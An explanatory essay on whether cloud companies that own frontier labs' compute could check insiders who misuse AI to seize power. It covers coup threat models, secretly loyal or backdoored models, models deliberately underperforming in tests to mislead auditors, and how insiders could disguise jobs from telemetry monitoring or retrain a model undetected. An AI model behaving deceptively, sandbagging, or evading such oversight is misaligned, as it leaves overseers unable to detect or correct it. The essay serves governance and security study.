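# Frontier AI Labs' Dependence on Outside Compute as a Check on Their Insiders

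## Who owns the machines that frontier labs use

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most frontier labs run their models on computers owned by other companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. This arrangement arose for commercial reasons, but it could also affect whether an insider can misuse a lab's AI. An insider is an executive, employee or small group with privileged access to the lab's models and machines, and might use AI that nobody outside the lab has seen to gain power. That would take a great many computers, which in most cases belong to another company. It is an open question whether that company would notice and could do anything about it.

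A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus the program that uses them. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. Inference is running a finished model to get outputs, such as answers to questions or the work of an agent, which is a copy of the model that carries out a task step by step with software tools. A model can run in as many copies as there are machines to hold them.

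Both jobs need specialized chips that do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon has Trainium. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. Fast cables join the racks into a cluster, a group of machines that can work together on one task. A data center is the building that supplies a cluster with power and cooling. Compute is the general word for processing capacity, and the compute owner is the company that owns or operates the machines a lab's models run on.

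The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report on the law blog Inside Privacy. An Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a standard unit of computing capacity, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need more than 3,000 years to complete such a run. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and serving its users, who now number around a billion. Most of the research half probably goes to experiments rather than final training runs.

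By the same estimates, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, 0.6 million. These figures have wide margins of error, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI's machines drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.

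OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies with data centers worldwide. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta is included for its size, though it has no cloud business. Smaller clouds that specialize in AI, such as CoreWeave, hold much of the rest. Epoch AI notes that the one exception among independent labs was Musk's xAI, which owned most of its machines before SpaceX bought it.

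Labs rent mainly because they cannot pay for the machines up front. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces, deal by deal, how lenders then supplied nearly the whole sum to other companies because Anthropic had promised to pay rent. Renting is also quicker, since developers already hold scarce resources, especially land with a large power connection. As a result, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed about $321 billion of leases that had yet to begin, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

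### Five forms of access

"Renting" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in who can do what to the machines. It helps to think of three sets of keys. Whoever holds the keys to the building can walk in and cut the power. The keys to the hardware let a company repair, replace or disconnect servers. The keys to the software decide who can log in and which programs run. The usual pattern, with plenty of variation between contracts, looks like this:

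| Form of access | Building | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud service | Cloud company, or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company runs the base layer that shares out the machines; the lab runs its own programs on top |
| Reserved capacity | Cloud company, or its landlord | Cloud company, which sets the machines aside for one lab | The same split, though the lab often controls more of each machine |
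| Site leased whole | A developer or operator | Cloud company | Cloud company manages the machines; the lab's work fills all of them |
| Self-directed data center | An owner or operator that builds and runs the site for the lab | The lab, or a leasing company, with a contractor to tend the machines | Mostly the lab |
| Ownership by the parent company | Parent, or its landlord | Parent | Parent and lab, inside one company |

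Customers of an ordinary cloud service rent servers from a shared pool and return them when they are done. Frontier labs are too big to rely on this, and the closest they come is short-term rental when demand exceeds what their long-term contracts supply. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company took $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and paid significantly more for it than for comparable long-term capacity.

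Cloud companies also run the labs' models on their own machines and sell access to customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the lab may have no operational control over these machines, and so cannot switch them to research. An insider at the lab would presumably find it just as hard to divert them.

Reserved capacity is a set of machines that the owner sets aside for one customer, who pays for them even when they are idle. A job that an insider secretly runs on a lab's idle reserved machines therefore need not increase the lab's bill. In April, Anthropic signed a long-term agreement for several gigawatts of Google's TPUs, with delivery from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

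A lab may also be the only user of an entire site. At Abilene, Texas, OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, equivalent to about a million H100s and drawing 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Another company, Crusoe, operates the building, which Oracle leases for 15 years, The Decoder reported when the financing closed. A technician at Abilene might therefore work for a firm that has no contract with OpenAI.

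A self-directed data center is built for one lab and run to its design, which gives the lab more control over the machines, though it may not own any of them or the site. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI controls the design of a campus in Milam County, Texas, including the cluster layout and cooling, while SB Energy, a SoftBank company, builds and operates it. Under Anthropic's version, Anthropic Direct, the company leases chips directly and houses them in dedicated facilities that contractors run. The first facility opened in 2026. Anthropic expects Direct to take a growing share of its compute spending, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

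The role of compute owner can be split among several firms. It is split among at least three at Lake Mariner, one of five sites in the Anthropic building program that Epoch AI examined. Project companies set up by TeraWulf, a developer, own the buildings. Fluidstack, a young cloud company, leases the space and sells Anthropic deployment and operating services. If Fluidstack stopped paying rent, Google could take over its lease. The TPU racks for the program belong to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only to borrow money, buy the racks and lease them to Anthropic. Fluidstack, the operator, matters most for a check on insiders because its staff handle the equipment.

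Finally, the lab may be part of the company that owns the machines. Google DeepMind is the clearest case of this vertical integration, though it has to share the machines with Google's cloud customers and other Google products. Meta's lab is in a similar position, although Meta rents some extra capacity from Google and CoreWeave.

Large labs mix these forms. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns each of its jobs to particular chips at a particular supplier, so Anthropic chooses where each job runs. This is convenient for the lab, and would also be convenient for any insider who controlled the software.

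### The insider problem

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what an insider might do with all this. It starts from the fact that nobody seizes power alone. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them refuse unlawful orders. In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson grants that military coups are very rare in mature democracies. He attributes this largely to soldiers, who in America are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a leader no longer has to win them over, and this protection weakens. Forethought names three risk factors.

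The first is exclusive access, where a few people may control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. Labs already use new models internally for months before release, and the most dangerous abilities may never reach the public. Access could narrow further within a lab, since management may restrict a strong model to a few staff for good security reasons, and fewer employees need to use it as AI takes over research. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, citing productivity. Forethought adds that senior figures influence how a lab allocates its compute and may steer more of it to their own projects.

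A second danger is what Forethought calls singular loyalty, where an AI is trained to put the instructions of one person or a small group ahead of the law or the institution's rules. This can happen openly. Forethought imagines a lab that replaces its senior engineers with AI systems trained to obey any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for stricter ethical limits, but management replies that these would reduce productivity, and the lab ends up with a workforce that will carry out harmful orders as long as no law forbids them.

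A model could also be secretly loyal, passing for an ordinary product while it advances the interests of someone its users know nothing about. Forethought judged that in 2025 it would have been very hard to build such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because doing so took a lot of skilled work that colleagues would see. If obedient AIs did the research instead, an executive could tell them to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model with no colleagues there to notice. That model could plant the same loyalty in its successors, until one of them was running inside a government or an army.

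These factors reinforce one another. A model's secret loyalty is easier to hide from auditors who have weaker AI, and the model could deliberately underperform in tests so that outsiders underestimate the AI available to whoever it serves. Not every system would need to be loyal. Davidson suggests in the interview that 10% of military systems would be enough for a plotter if the other 90% stood idle in the confusion.

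All of this was a forecast. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three factors depended on AI much more capable than what then existed, and that the two kinds of loyalty also required governments and armies to use such AI. How likely the whole chain is remains a matter of judgment, but the part about compute is fairly solid, because AI workers that replaced human accomplices would still have to run somewhere. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company might afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system. Those copies would need chips housed in buildings, which is why the buildings' owner matters and why Forethought's proposed safeguards include telling outsiders how a lab is using its compute.

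### Two cases, and what a check requires

Two invented cases make the problem easier to handle.

In the first case, an executive secretly runs thousands of copies of an unreleased model, which needs no further training. The executive starts the copies as agents on capacity the lab has paid for, labels them as a routine research project, and sets them to work on political strategy and on finding weaknesses in other people's software. Suppose there are 5,000 copies and each uses ten H100-equivalents, a generous allowance given that one server can usually handle many conversations at once. Together they would use 50,000 H100-equivalents, which is a large installation by ordinary standards but about 4% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

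In the second case, a small team secretly retrains a model that the lab is about to release, so that it favors the team's interests when an opportunity arises but otherwise behaves normally. Retraining usually takes far less computation than the original training and might be finished in days. The lab then releases the altered model, unaware of the change. After that, the model does harm through ordinary inference on machines all over the world, and the traffic need not look unusual.

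The executive has to keep using the machines for as long as the scheme runs, so a compute owner has weeks or months to notice. The team needs the machines only briefly, for the retraining, and an owner who misses it may not get another chance to catch them.

For the compute owner to be a check in either case, three things have to happen. First, a person or automatic system at the company has to notice some sign of the scheme and distinguish it from the thousands of legitimate jobs a lab runs. Second, the company has to decide that the sign is its business. It must suspect a customer worth billions of dollars on incomplete evidence and work out whom to ask, when the natural contact at the lab may be the person responsible. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have conflicting interests in this decision because, as Forlini reports, they are investors in Anthropic, customers for its models and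 rivals to it. Third, the company has to act, for example by cutting off the machines or by warning the lab's board or the authorities. It needs the legal right and the technical means to do so, and it has to act before the scheme succeeds.

All three steps must work to stop an insider, so the check can be weak even when the odds at each step are reasonable. If the owner noticed half of all such schemes, decided to intervene in half of those, and acted in time in half of the cases where it intervened, it would stop one in eight.

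## The case for compute owners as a check, and the case against

The idea that compute owners could police AI began as a way for governments to check what AI companies told them. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. The order gave officials no way to tell whether a report was accurate or whether a company had failed to send one. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute owners help officials check, since a company that bills for computing must already know roughly how much its customers use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most of the proposal would work under any similar rule.

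### Four capacities

Heim and colleagues think that a compute owner can act in four capacities, which they call security, record keeping, verification and enforcement.

Security means protecting a lab's models and data from theft and sabotage. The compute owner guards the building, keeps the hardware's built-in software up to date, filters network traffic and separates one customer's work from another's. The lab handles its own side, including which employees can log in and what each may do. Heim and colleagues expect good practice on both sides to stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not government-backed hackers. These practices would do even less to stop an insider, because the lab issued the insider's login and the compute owner has no say in who gets one.

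Record keeping is the least demanding capacity because compute owners already do most of it. To send bills, fix faults and detect fraud, they need to know who rented which machines and for how long. Heim and colleagues want the law to require such records so that investigators can work out who did what after an accident or a crime. They say this matters most where a developer may have broken the law and kept poor records of its own. Owners would not have to study the records, and regulators could get summary figures on request but details only for an investigation.

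Verification takes more effort, because the compute owner has to check what its customer says. Suppose a lab that must report large training runs tells the owner it is using a cluster to train several small models. The owner can estimate how much computation the machines did (compute accounting). It can also infer from telemetry (automatic readings such as power draw and network traffic) whether they were training a model or running one (workload classification). If the lab's account doesn't match this evidence, the owner asks for an explanation, and alerts the regulator if the explanation is poor. Heim and colleagues expect this to work for very large jobs. The owner could not learn what data a model was trained on, or what its users asked it to do, without reading the customer's code or data.

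A compute owner can enforce rules by withholding machines. It could refuse to start a large training run until the lab proves that it has notified the government, slow down a suspicious job while somebody investigates, or close the account. Closing accounts is routine, but blocking one model while leaving the customer's other work alone is much harder, and Heim and colleagues say that no owner can currently do it without seeing the customer's code or data. They also point out that an owner need not discover a violation itself, since it could act on intelligence from the police, for example.

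### The comparison with banks

Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and turn some of them away at the gate. Banks are the closer parallel, and the one Heim and colleagues develop. A bank has to verify who its customers are, keep records of their payments, question unusual payments, and report or block those that look criminal. Governments rely on banks for this because payments already pass through them, and no government could monitor every account itself.

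The newsletter Interconnected argued in 2023 that the arrangement would be easier to run for cloud providers than for banks. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, 36 of them with assets above $100 billion, but only a handful of cloud providers that matter for AI. Most of the big providers also run computer systems for banks, so they know what financial regulators demand. New duties would probably entrench the largest providers, though. Microsoft and OpenAI had both promoted the idea, which Interconnected called unsurprising.

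Heim and colleagues also borrow some details from banking. Banks look harder at risky clients, and sometimes commission intelligence reports on whoever ultimately controls a company. Compute owners could do the same for the few customers that rent enough machines to train a frontier model. They should also expect similar evasion. Criminals split a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit, and a developer could split a training run among several cloud companies.

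### From companies to insiders

In all of this, the suspect is the customer as a whole. Heim and colleagues discuss companies that hide their work from a government, and Interconnected discusses terrorists and blacklisted Chinese firms. Neither discusses an executive who hides work from his own company.

Other writers worry about insiders too, but they mostly propose checks other than compute owners. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, study AI systems that a company uses only internally, and treat an undetected accumulation of power as one of two main dangers. They recommend rules on which employees may use the strongest systems, a board and a technical team to supervise that use, and disclosure to government agencies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers staff who use internal models for bioweapons or large cyberattacks,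 and staff who tamper with the models, perhaps together with a foreign government or a criminal gang.

Forethought regards senior executives as the greatest insider threat. It wants labs to disclose who is using their AI, for what, and with how much compute. The information should go to many of the lab's employees, government officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors, with an edited version for the public. Telling several parties makes it more likely that someone will notice a problem and be able to intervene. The auditors need enough access to verify the lab's disclosures. Forethought also suggests requiring more people's approval for projects that use a lot of compute.

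One of Forethought's proposals comes close to giving compute owners a role, though they are not on its list of recipients. Forethought favors vertical disintegration, where different companies handle different stages of production, because this spreads decisions among more people. Its examples are separate firms that adapt models or sell access to them, and labs that leave chip design to others. A lab that rents its compute is separated from its suppliers in much the same way.

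So one group of writers has the machinery and another has the suspect. Put together, they make a better argument than either makes alone.

AI is attractive to a plotter because it replaces people who might refuse to help. A lab that rents its computers still depends on some people who could refuse, and they work for another company. Their managers do not answer to the lab's chief executive, and their lawyers worry about their own employer's liability. The chief executive can replace an inconvenient security team at the lab, and can probably get round an internal oversight board, but cannot fire anyone at Oracle. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, and puts more trust in those that no single party can remove. A compute owner's control of the building and the power supply seems to be one of those safeguards for as long as the lab rents.

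A different comparison with banks fits insiders better than the usual one. When accountants audit a company, they often ask its bank to confirm the balance directly, because a dishonest finance director can alter the company's books but not the bank's copy. A compute owner's records could serve the same purpose for an auditor of a frontier lab. If a team secretly retrained a model shortly before its release, it could write in the lab's log that training ended on a Monday. The owner's records might show the same cluster running at full capacity until Thursday, which would give the auditor something to ask about. The records would not prove that anybody had planted a hidden loyalty, but they would show the auditor where to look, even if the owner had noticed nothing at the time.

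This would only work if somebody compared the two sets of records before the altered model did damage. It also assumes that the retraining stands out from the many experiments a lab runs every week. Forethought recommends that labs take a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training and store copies in several safe places, so that anyone can later check whether the weights have changed. That tests for tampering more directly, but a fingerprint taken after the team had finished retraining would match the altered model. The owner's records might then be the only independent evidence of when the training really stopped.

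A compute owner might also keep some plots from starting. Forethought suspects that many people who could seize power would try only if an easy opportunity came along. A modest chance that someone at a cloud company will ask questions may deter them. A determined plotter would be more likely to plan around that risk.

### When the suspect speaks for the customer

The case against starts with the fact that insiders are authorized to use the machines. Many of the checks banks use to look for clients who break the rules are identity checks. Interconnected argues that the same goes for clouds, and that who the customer is matters more than how much compute it uses. It proposes that clouds compare their customers with government blacklists and automatically report any unknown company that suddenly starts renting AI chips. OpenAI would easily pass both tests, and so would a corrupt executive there,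 because the customer on record would still be OpenAI.

Asking a lab to explain its compute use is a limited check, because the insider may be the person who gives the explanation. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what they will use a cluster for, and that the owner then test the declaration against telemetry. If an executive were secretly running thousands of copies of an unreleased model, the lab might declare that the cluster was running AI agents for research. The telemetry would be consistent with that, since the cluster would in fact be running agents. If the owner still had doubts and called the lab, it would reach someone on the infrastructure team, who would quite possibly ask the executive.

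Banks have the same problem when a finance director steals from his employer. He has authority to make payments, so each theft looks to the bank like a valid instruction from the company. Many companies therefore require a second signature on large payments. A lab and its compute owner could agree on a similar requirement, but they would have to do so before a lab executive had a reason to object.

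Job size is not much of a clue either. Heim and colleagues want compute owners to ignore most jobs and focus on the few large enough to involve a frontier model. That makes sense for catching someone who trains such a model in secret. But a frontier lab routinely trains and runs enormous models, so its account is full of jobs that would look alarming on anyone else's. The executive's 5,000 copies, at about 4% of Anthropic's compute, would hardly stand out, and a short retraining job might be too small to attract attention.

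These jobs would be distinguished by their purpose, which is the hardest thing for a compute owner to learn. An owner may know how much computing a lab does without ever learning what it is for. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies look at customers' data only with permission, to keep the machines working, or when legally compelled. Labs would like them to have even less access. When a cloud company runs a lab's model and sells access to it, the company ideally has little or no access to the model's weights, even though the model is running on its own machines, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries.

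Even a compute owner with full access might not be able to tell that insiders were trying to seize power. Forethought warns that an AI model may struggle to recognize, within a single session, that it is helping someone do so. Some of the work would resemble lawful lobbying. An AI searching for weaknesses in other people's software could be helping to attack it or to fix it, and the pattern might become clear only over many sessions. Forethought therefore wants reviewers to know each user's role and duties, so they can spot work that falls outside them. A compute owner would lack that context. It may not even know which employee started a computing job, because the lab assigns the logins.

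Closer inspection of a lab's computing faces a more general objection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses chips that could examine the computations running on them for signs of malicious use. It argues that requiring this in every frontier chip would at the very least create a government-mandated security hole, and at worst let the government watch all AI computing. It accepts that rules on compute can serve some narrower domestic aims, but concludes that compute governance "simply is not suitable" for governing frontier AI at home more broadly. The argument is about government regulation, not insiders, but it also applies to any plan to have machines or their owners inspect a lab's work to discover its purpose. It is much weaker against using existing billing records or a power switch that the owner already controls.

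### What the disagreement turns on

The objections are strongest against the hope that a compute owner would notice a plot by itself, and weaker if somebody else raises the alarm. Suppose an engineer at the lab discovers that the executive's research project has no researchers on it and tells the board. The board could ask the compute owner what had been running, get an answer that the executive had no chance to edit, and then ask the owner to disconnect the machines. Heim and colleagues allow for this when they say that enforcement can rely on information from outside the compute owner.

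Even a check that usually fails could be useful alongside others. Stix and colleagues recommend stacking several imperfect safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses. By that reasoning, a compute owner that stopped only one plot in eight would be worth having, provided that nobody relaxed the lab's internal safeguards because of it.

How much more we can expect from compute owners depends partly on what they can see. Optimists think that records of the amount and type of computing will sometimes be enough to raise suspicion, or at least to confirm it. Sceptics reply that misuse by insiders would be almost impossible to distinguish from a frontier lab's normal work. The question is mostly technical, and the answer may differ between an ordinary cloud service and a site that a lab has designed for itself.

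The owner's motives are harder to measure. The favorable argument assumes that the owner's managers are independent of the lab, but they may have billions of dollars of revenue and investment that depend on it. Heim and colleagues themselves say that close financial ties give a developer and its compute owner unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports to a regulator. A manager who would help a lab mislead the government is also unlikely to challenge the lab's chief executive over an odd pattern of use.

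An owner that wanted to intervene would still need the power to do so. It can physically shut off a data center's electricity, but its contract with the lab might not allow that, and it might not be able to stop one insider without also cutting off many innocent users. In that case, its managers would want strong evidence before acting, which the owner is unlikely to have.

These arguments assume that labs keep renting compute, but Anthropic and OpenAI are taking more control of the data centers they use. If that continues, compute owners could lose much of their leverage by the time AI is capable enough for an insider to attempt a takeover with it.

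## The case that compute owners are a danger of their own

Supporters and sceptics of the check disagree about how well a compute owner would guard against a lab's insiders. A third view is that the owner is itself a danger. A company that can stop a lab's insiders can also threaten to stop the whole lab unless it gets something in return. It can also copy the lab's work or take sides when the lab's leaders quarrel. If this view is right, renting compute may move power from the lab to its supplier without limiting how much power one group can hold.

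The evidence for this view comes from people concerned with other issues: computer security, fair competition and a dispute between one lab and the Pentagon. Some of it applies to insiders better than the rest.

### Who can reach the weights

A model's weights have to be on the machines that run it, so a lab can protect them no better than its compute owners can. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made this argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He was criticizing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In that policy, Anthropic had promised to strongly protect its more capable models from several kinds of thieves, including corporate espionage teams.

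Anthropic's Claude models run in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centers, and they had just become available on Microsoft's cloud too when Habryka raised this danger. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a team to take the models' weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could doctor the access logs, or divert a new copy of the model to a different machine, and then read the weights out of memory.

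The dispute was about whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders of the lab whose model they host. In its policy, Anthropic made no promise about "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Before Anthropic widened this exception in May 2025, it explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors too. He estimated that the exception covered 50 to 100 people on that reading, and 2,000 to 3,000 if it included suppliers' staff.

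Two people from Anthropic replied. One, Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applied the same standard in the cloud as everywhere else and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether this meant even a cloud company's top executives could not extract the weights. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May change dealt with the concern. The two statements are compatible only because the standard excluded the people Habryka was worried about.

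Holden Karnofsky said the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He thought it natural to count anyone with authorized access as an insider, whoever employed them, and doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such access. Habryka replied that authorization didn't matter, because a data center executive can more or less walk up to the machines. Karnofsky also doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve a theft given how capable AI was at the time. Habryka also thought it unlikely, guessing a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

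Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording, and Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, dropping the fixed lists of controls for future models. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up top-level research, labs ensure that even malicious insiders with the fullest access cannot use it to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions should bind employees and contractors, including the chief executive. This directly addresses the insider problem, but it is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone.

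The rewrite did not settle how to classify a supplier's staff. The policy's change log justifies the May 2025 exception on the grounds that only a small number of "employees" might be capable of stealing a model, which fits Habryka's reading of the word better than Karnofsky's.

A theft of this kind would repeat the case of the executive with 5,000 secret copies, but at the compute supplier instead of the lab. A hyperscaler executive who had the weights could run the copies on the company's own machines, where the lab's monitoring would not cover them and there would be no outside compute owner to notice. A lab executive who wanted copies of a model beyond the reach of colleagues could also work with a willing partner at the supplier.

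### Suppliers that are also rivals

A compute owner may not need to steal anything. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC staff's report on what they learned, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), omits many names to protect business secrets, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding describes. The companies' evidence stops in September 2024.

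More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, training methods and source code, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. In at least one, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and a company described them as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. An internal document from one of the five companies described the risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research.

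The FTC staff also reported that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the lab's, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. Another term effectively prevented a lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Staff said the cloud companies had used their rights to varying degrees.

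Leaving such a partner is slow. The labs had promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' clouds, and at the time Amazon and Google offered their chips only through their own clouds. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

The FTC staff were studying competition and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Much of what they found, such as a supplier's knowledge of revenue or chip plans, helps a company win customers but would not help anyone seize a country. A supplier's access to unreleased models and a lab's leaders is more worrying, because it puts the supplier in a good position to back one faction against another.

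If a lab's board discovered the executive's secret copies and dismissed him, he could ask the compute owner for machines and for jobs for the staff loyal to him. If the owner already had a right to use the lab's technology, the executive could be back at work quickly. Microsoft offered to hire Sam Altman after OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023, though that dispute was quite different.

Labs still worry about suppliers that also compete with them. Forlini reports that Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete with it. A prospectus lists almost anything that might go wrong, so the warning is only weak evidence that the suppliers will do either.

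### Pressure through suppliers

A government can also turn a lab's suppliers against the lab. The Pentagon came close to doing so in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the United States had previously reserved for foreign companies such as Huawei. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to the law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

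That sentence did not name the cloud companies, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military, and renting machines to Anthropic is plainly commercial activity. Taken literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute. That threat was much larger than losing the Pentagon's business. Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026) valued Anthropic's defense contract at $200 million, while the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of the year.

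Hegseth's announcement went further than the law allowed. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argued that a designation could only restrict the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) agreed that the ban appeared to exceed the statute, but warned that officials could still enforce it informally. The Pentagon's formal notice, which arrived the following week, was narrower than the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the notice covered only customers who used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts.

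The cloud companies kept doing business with Anthropic after the designation. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Amazon and Google kept offering Claude to their other customers, according to a news story reposted by Spiegelstuff (2026), while Amazon helped military users switch to alternatives on its cloud. These statements were mostly about selling Claude, but the companies also kept renting machines to Anthropic. Google signed its TPU deal with Anthropic in April, and in October Forlini still listed all three as Anthropic's main cloud suppliers. SpaceX, another military contractor, agreed between May and October to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute.

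Hegseth's ban nominally covered the cloud suppliers, but it did not make them leave. They had a lot of money at stake and a good legal argument for staying. A smaller supplier, or one facing a broader law, might have given in. Private pressure would also be harder to detect. If a cloud company delivered a lab's machines three months late to please an official, outsiders would probably blame the usual construction delays.

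A president or general might misuse AI to gain power, just as a lab insider might, and a lab that refused to help would be an obstacle. A government that can pressure the lab's compute suppliers has another way to overcome that refusal. The same pressure could be useful against a corrupt lab executive, if officials learned of the plot and had no quicker way to stop it.

### When two organizations can block each other

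One could reply that two organizations that can block each other are safer than one that nobody can block. Forethought's case for splitting AI work among several companies relies on a similar idea. Some invented numbers help show when that idea is right.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab's leaders will try to use its AI to seize power, and an independent 10% chance that the compute owner's leaders will. If each needed the other's help to succeed, both would have to try, and the danger would be 1%. If either could succeed alone, the danger would be 19%, almost twice the 10% for a lab that owned its machines and answered to nobody.

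The reply therefore depends on the owner being able to stop the lab without being able to take over its models. Cutting the power to a building can stop the lab without giving the owner control of its models. For that, the owner would need a readable copy of the weights and people who know how to use it. A legal right to use the models would make a takeover much easier, because the owner could then do it openly.

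Microsoft failed this test in 2023, by its chief executive's account. Satya Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would "have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that it also had the people, the computers and the data, as FTC staff noted. Amazon and Google are harder to judge, since much of what they may do with Anthropic's technology is secret, but both develop frontier models and so have the skills to use Claude's weights. Confidential computing, which keeps a customer's code and data unreadable to the machine's operator, would make it harder for an owner to take over a lab's work without weakening the owner's ability to shut the machines off. A data center developer such as TeraWulf, which supplies the buildings at Lake Mariner, passes much more easily, because it could presumably cut the power there but has no frontier lab of its own.

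An outside owner that has access to the weights but misses most plots could be worse than no outside owner. If it stopped only one plot in eight, it would reduce the danger from the lab's leaders from 10% to 8.75%. The overall danger would still rise if the owner's own leaders had more than about a 1.4% chance of seizing power with the models. Habryka's 6% isn't comparable to that 1.4%, because a company that stole a model to improve its products would not be trying to seize power. The calculation assumes that the two companies' leaders would plot independently. If they plotted together, neither would block the other.

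Even an owner that can only stop a lab has some power to coerce it. The owner could demand a license to the lab's models in exchange for keeping the machines on, and so use its power to stop the lab to take it over. The threat is more believable if the owner would lose little by carrying it out. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the partner's machines or use them itself. When chips are scarce, it could do the same after deliberately cutting the partner off.

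A lab can protect itself by renting from several companies, and Anthropic's software for moving jobs between suppliers partly serves this purpose. But using several suppliers puts copies of the weights in more companies' buildings. It also makes each supplier less able to stop an insider, who could move the work to another supplier.

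## What a compute owner can see of a lab's work

Compute owners collect data to bill customers and keep machines running, not to learn what a lab is computing, and customers would object if owners tried to find out. An owner that wanted to catch an insider would have to start with the data it already has.

Heim and colleagues sorted these data into five layers, using the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and six interviews with compute owners. Each layer could also reveal something about an insider:

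| Layer | Examples | Does the owner collect it? | What it might reveal about an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Names, payment details, time and internet address of each login | Yes | A login at an odd hour or from an odd place |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Extra machines, if the lab pays for them separately |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the site running | Idle machines that become busy, and the size of some jobs |
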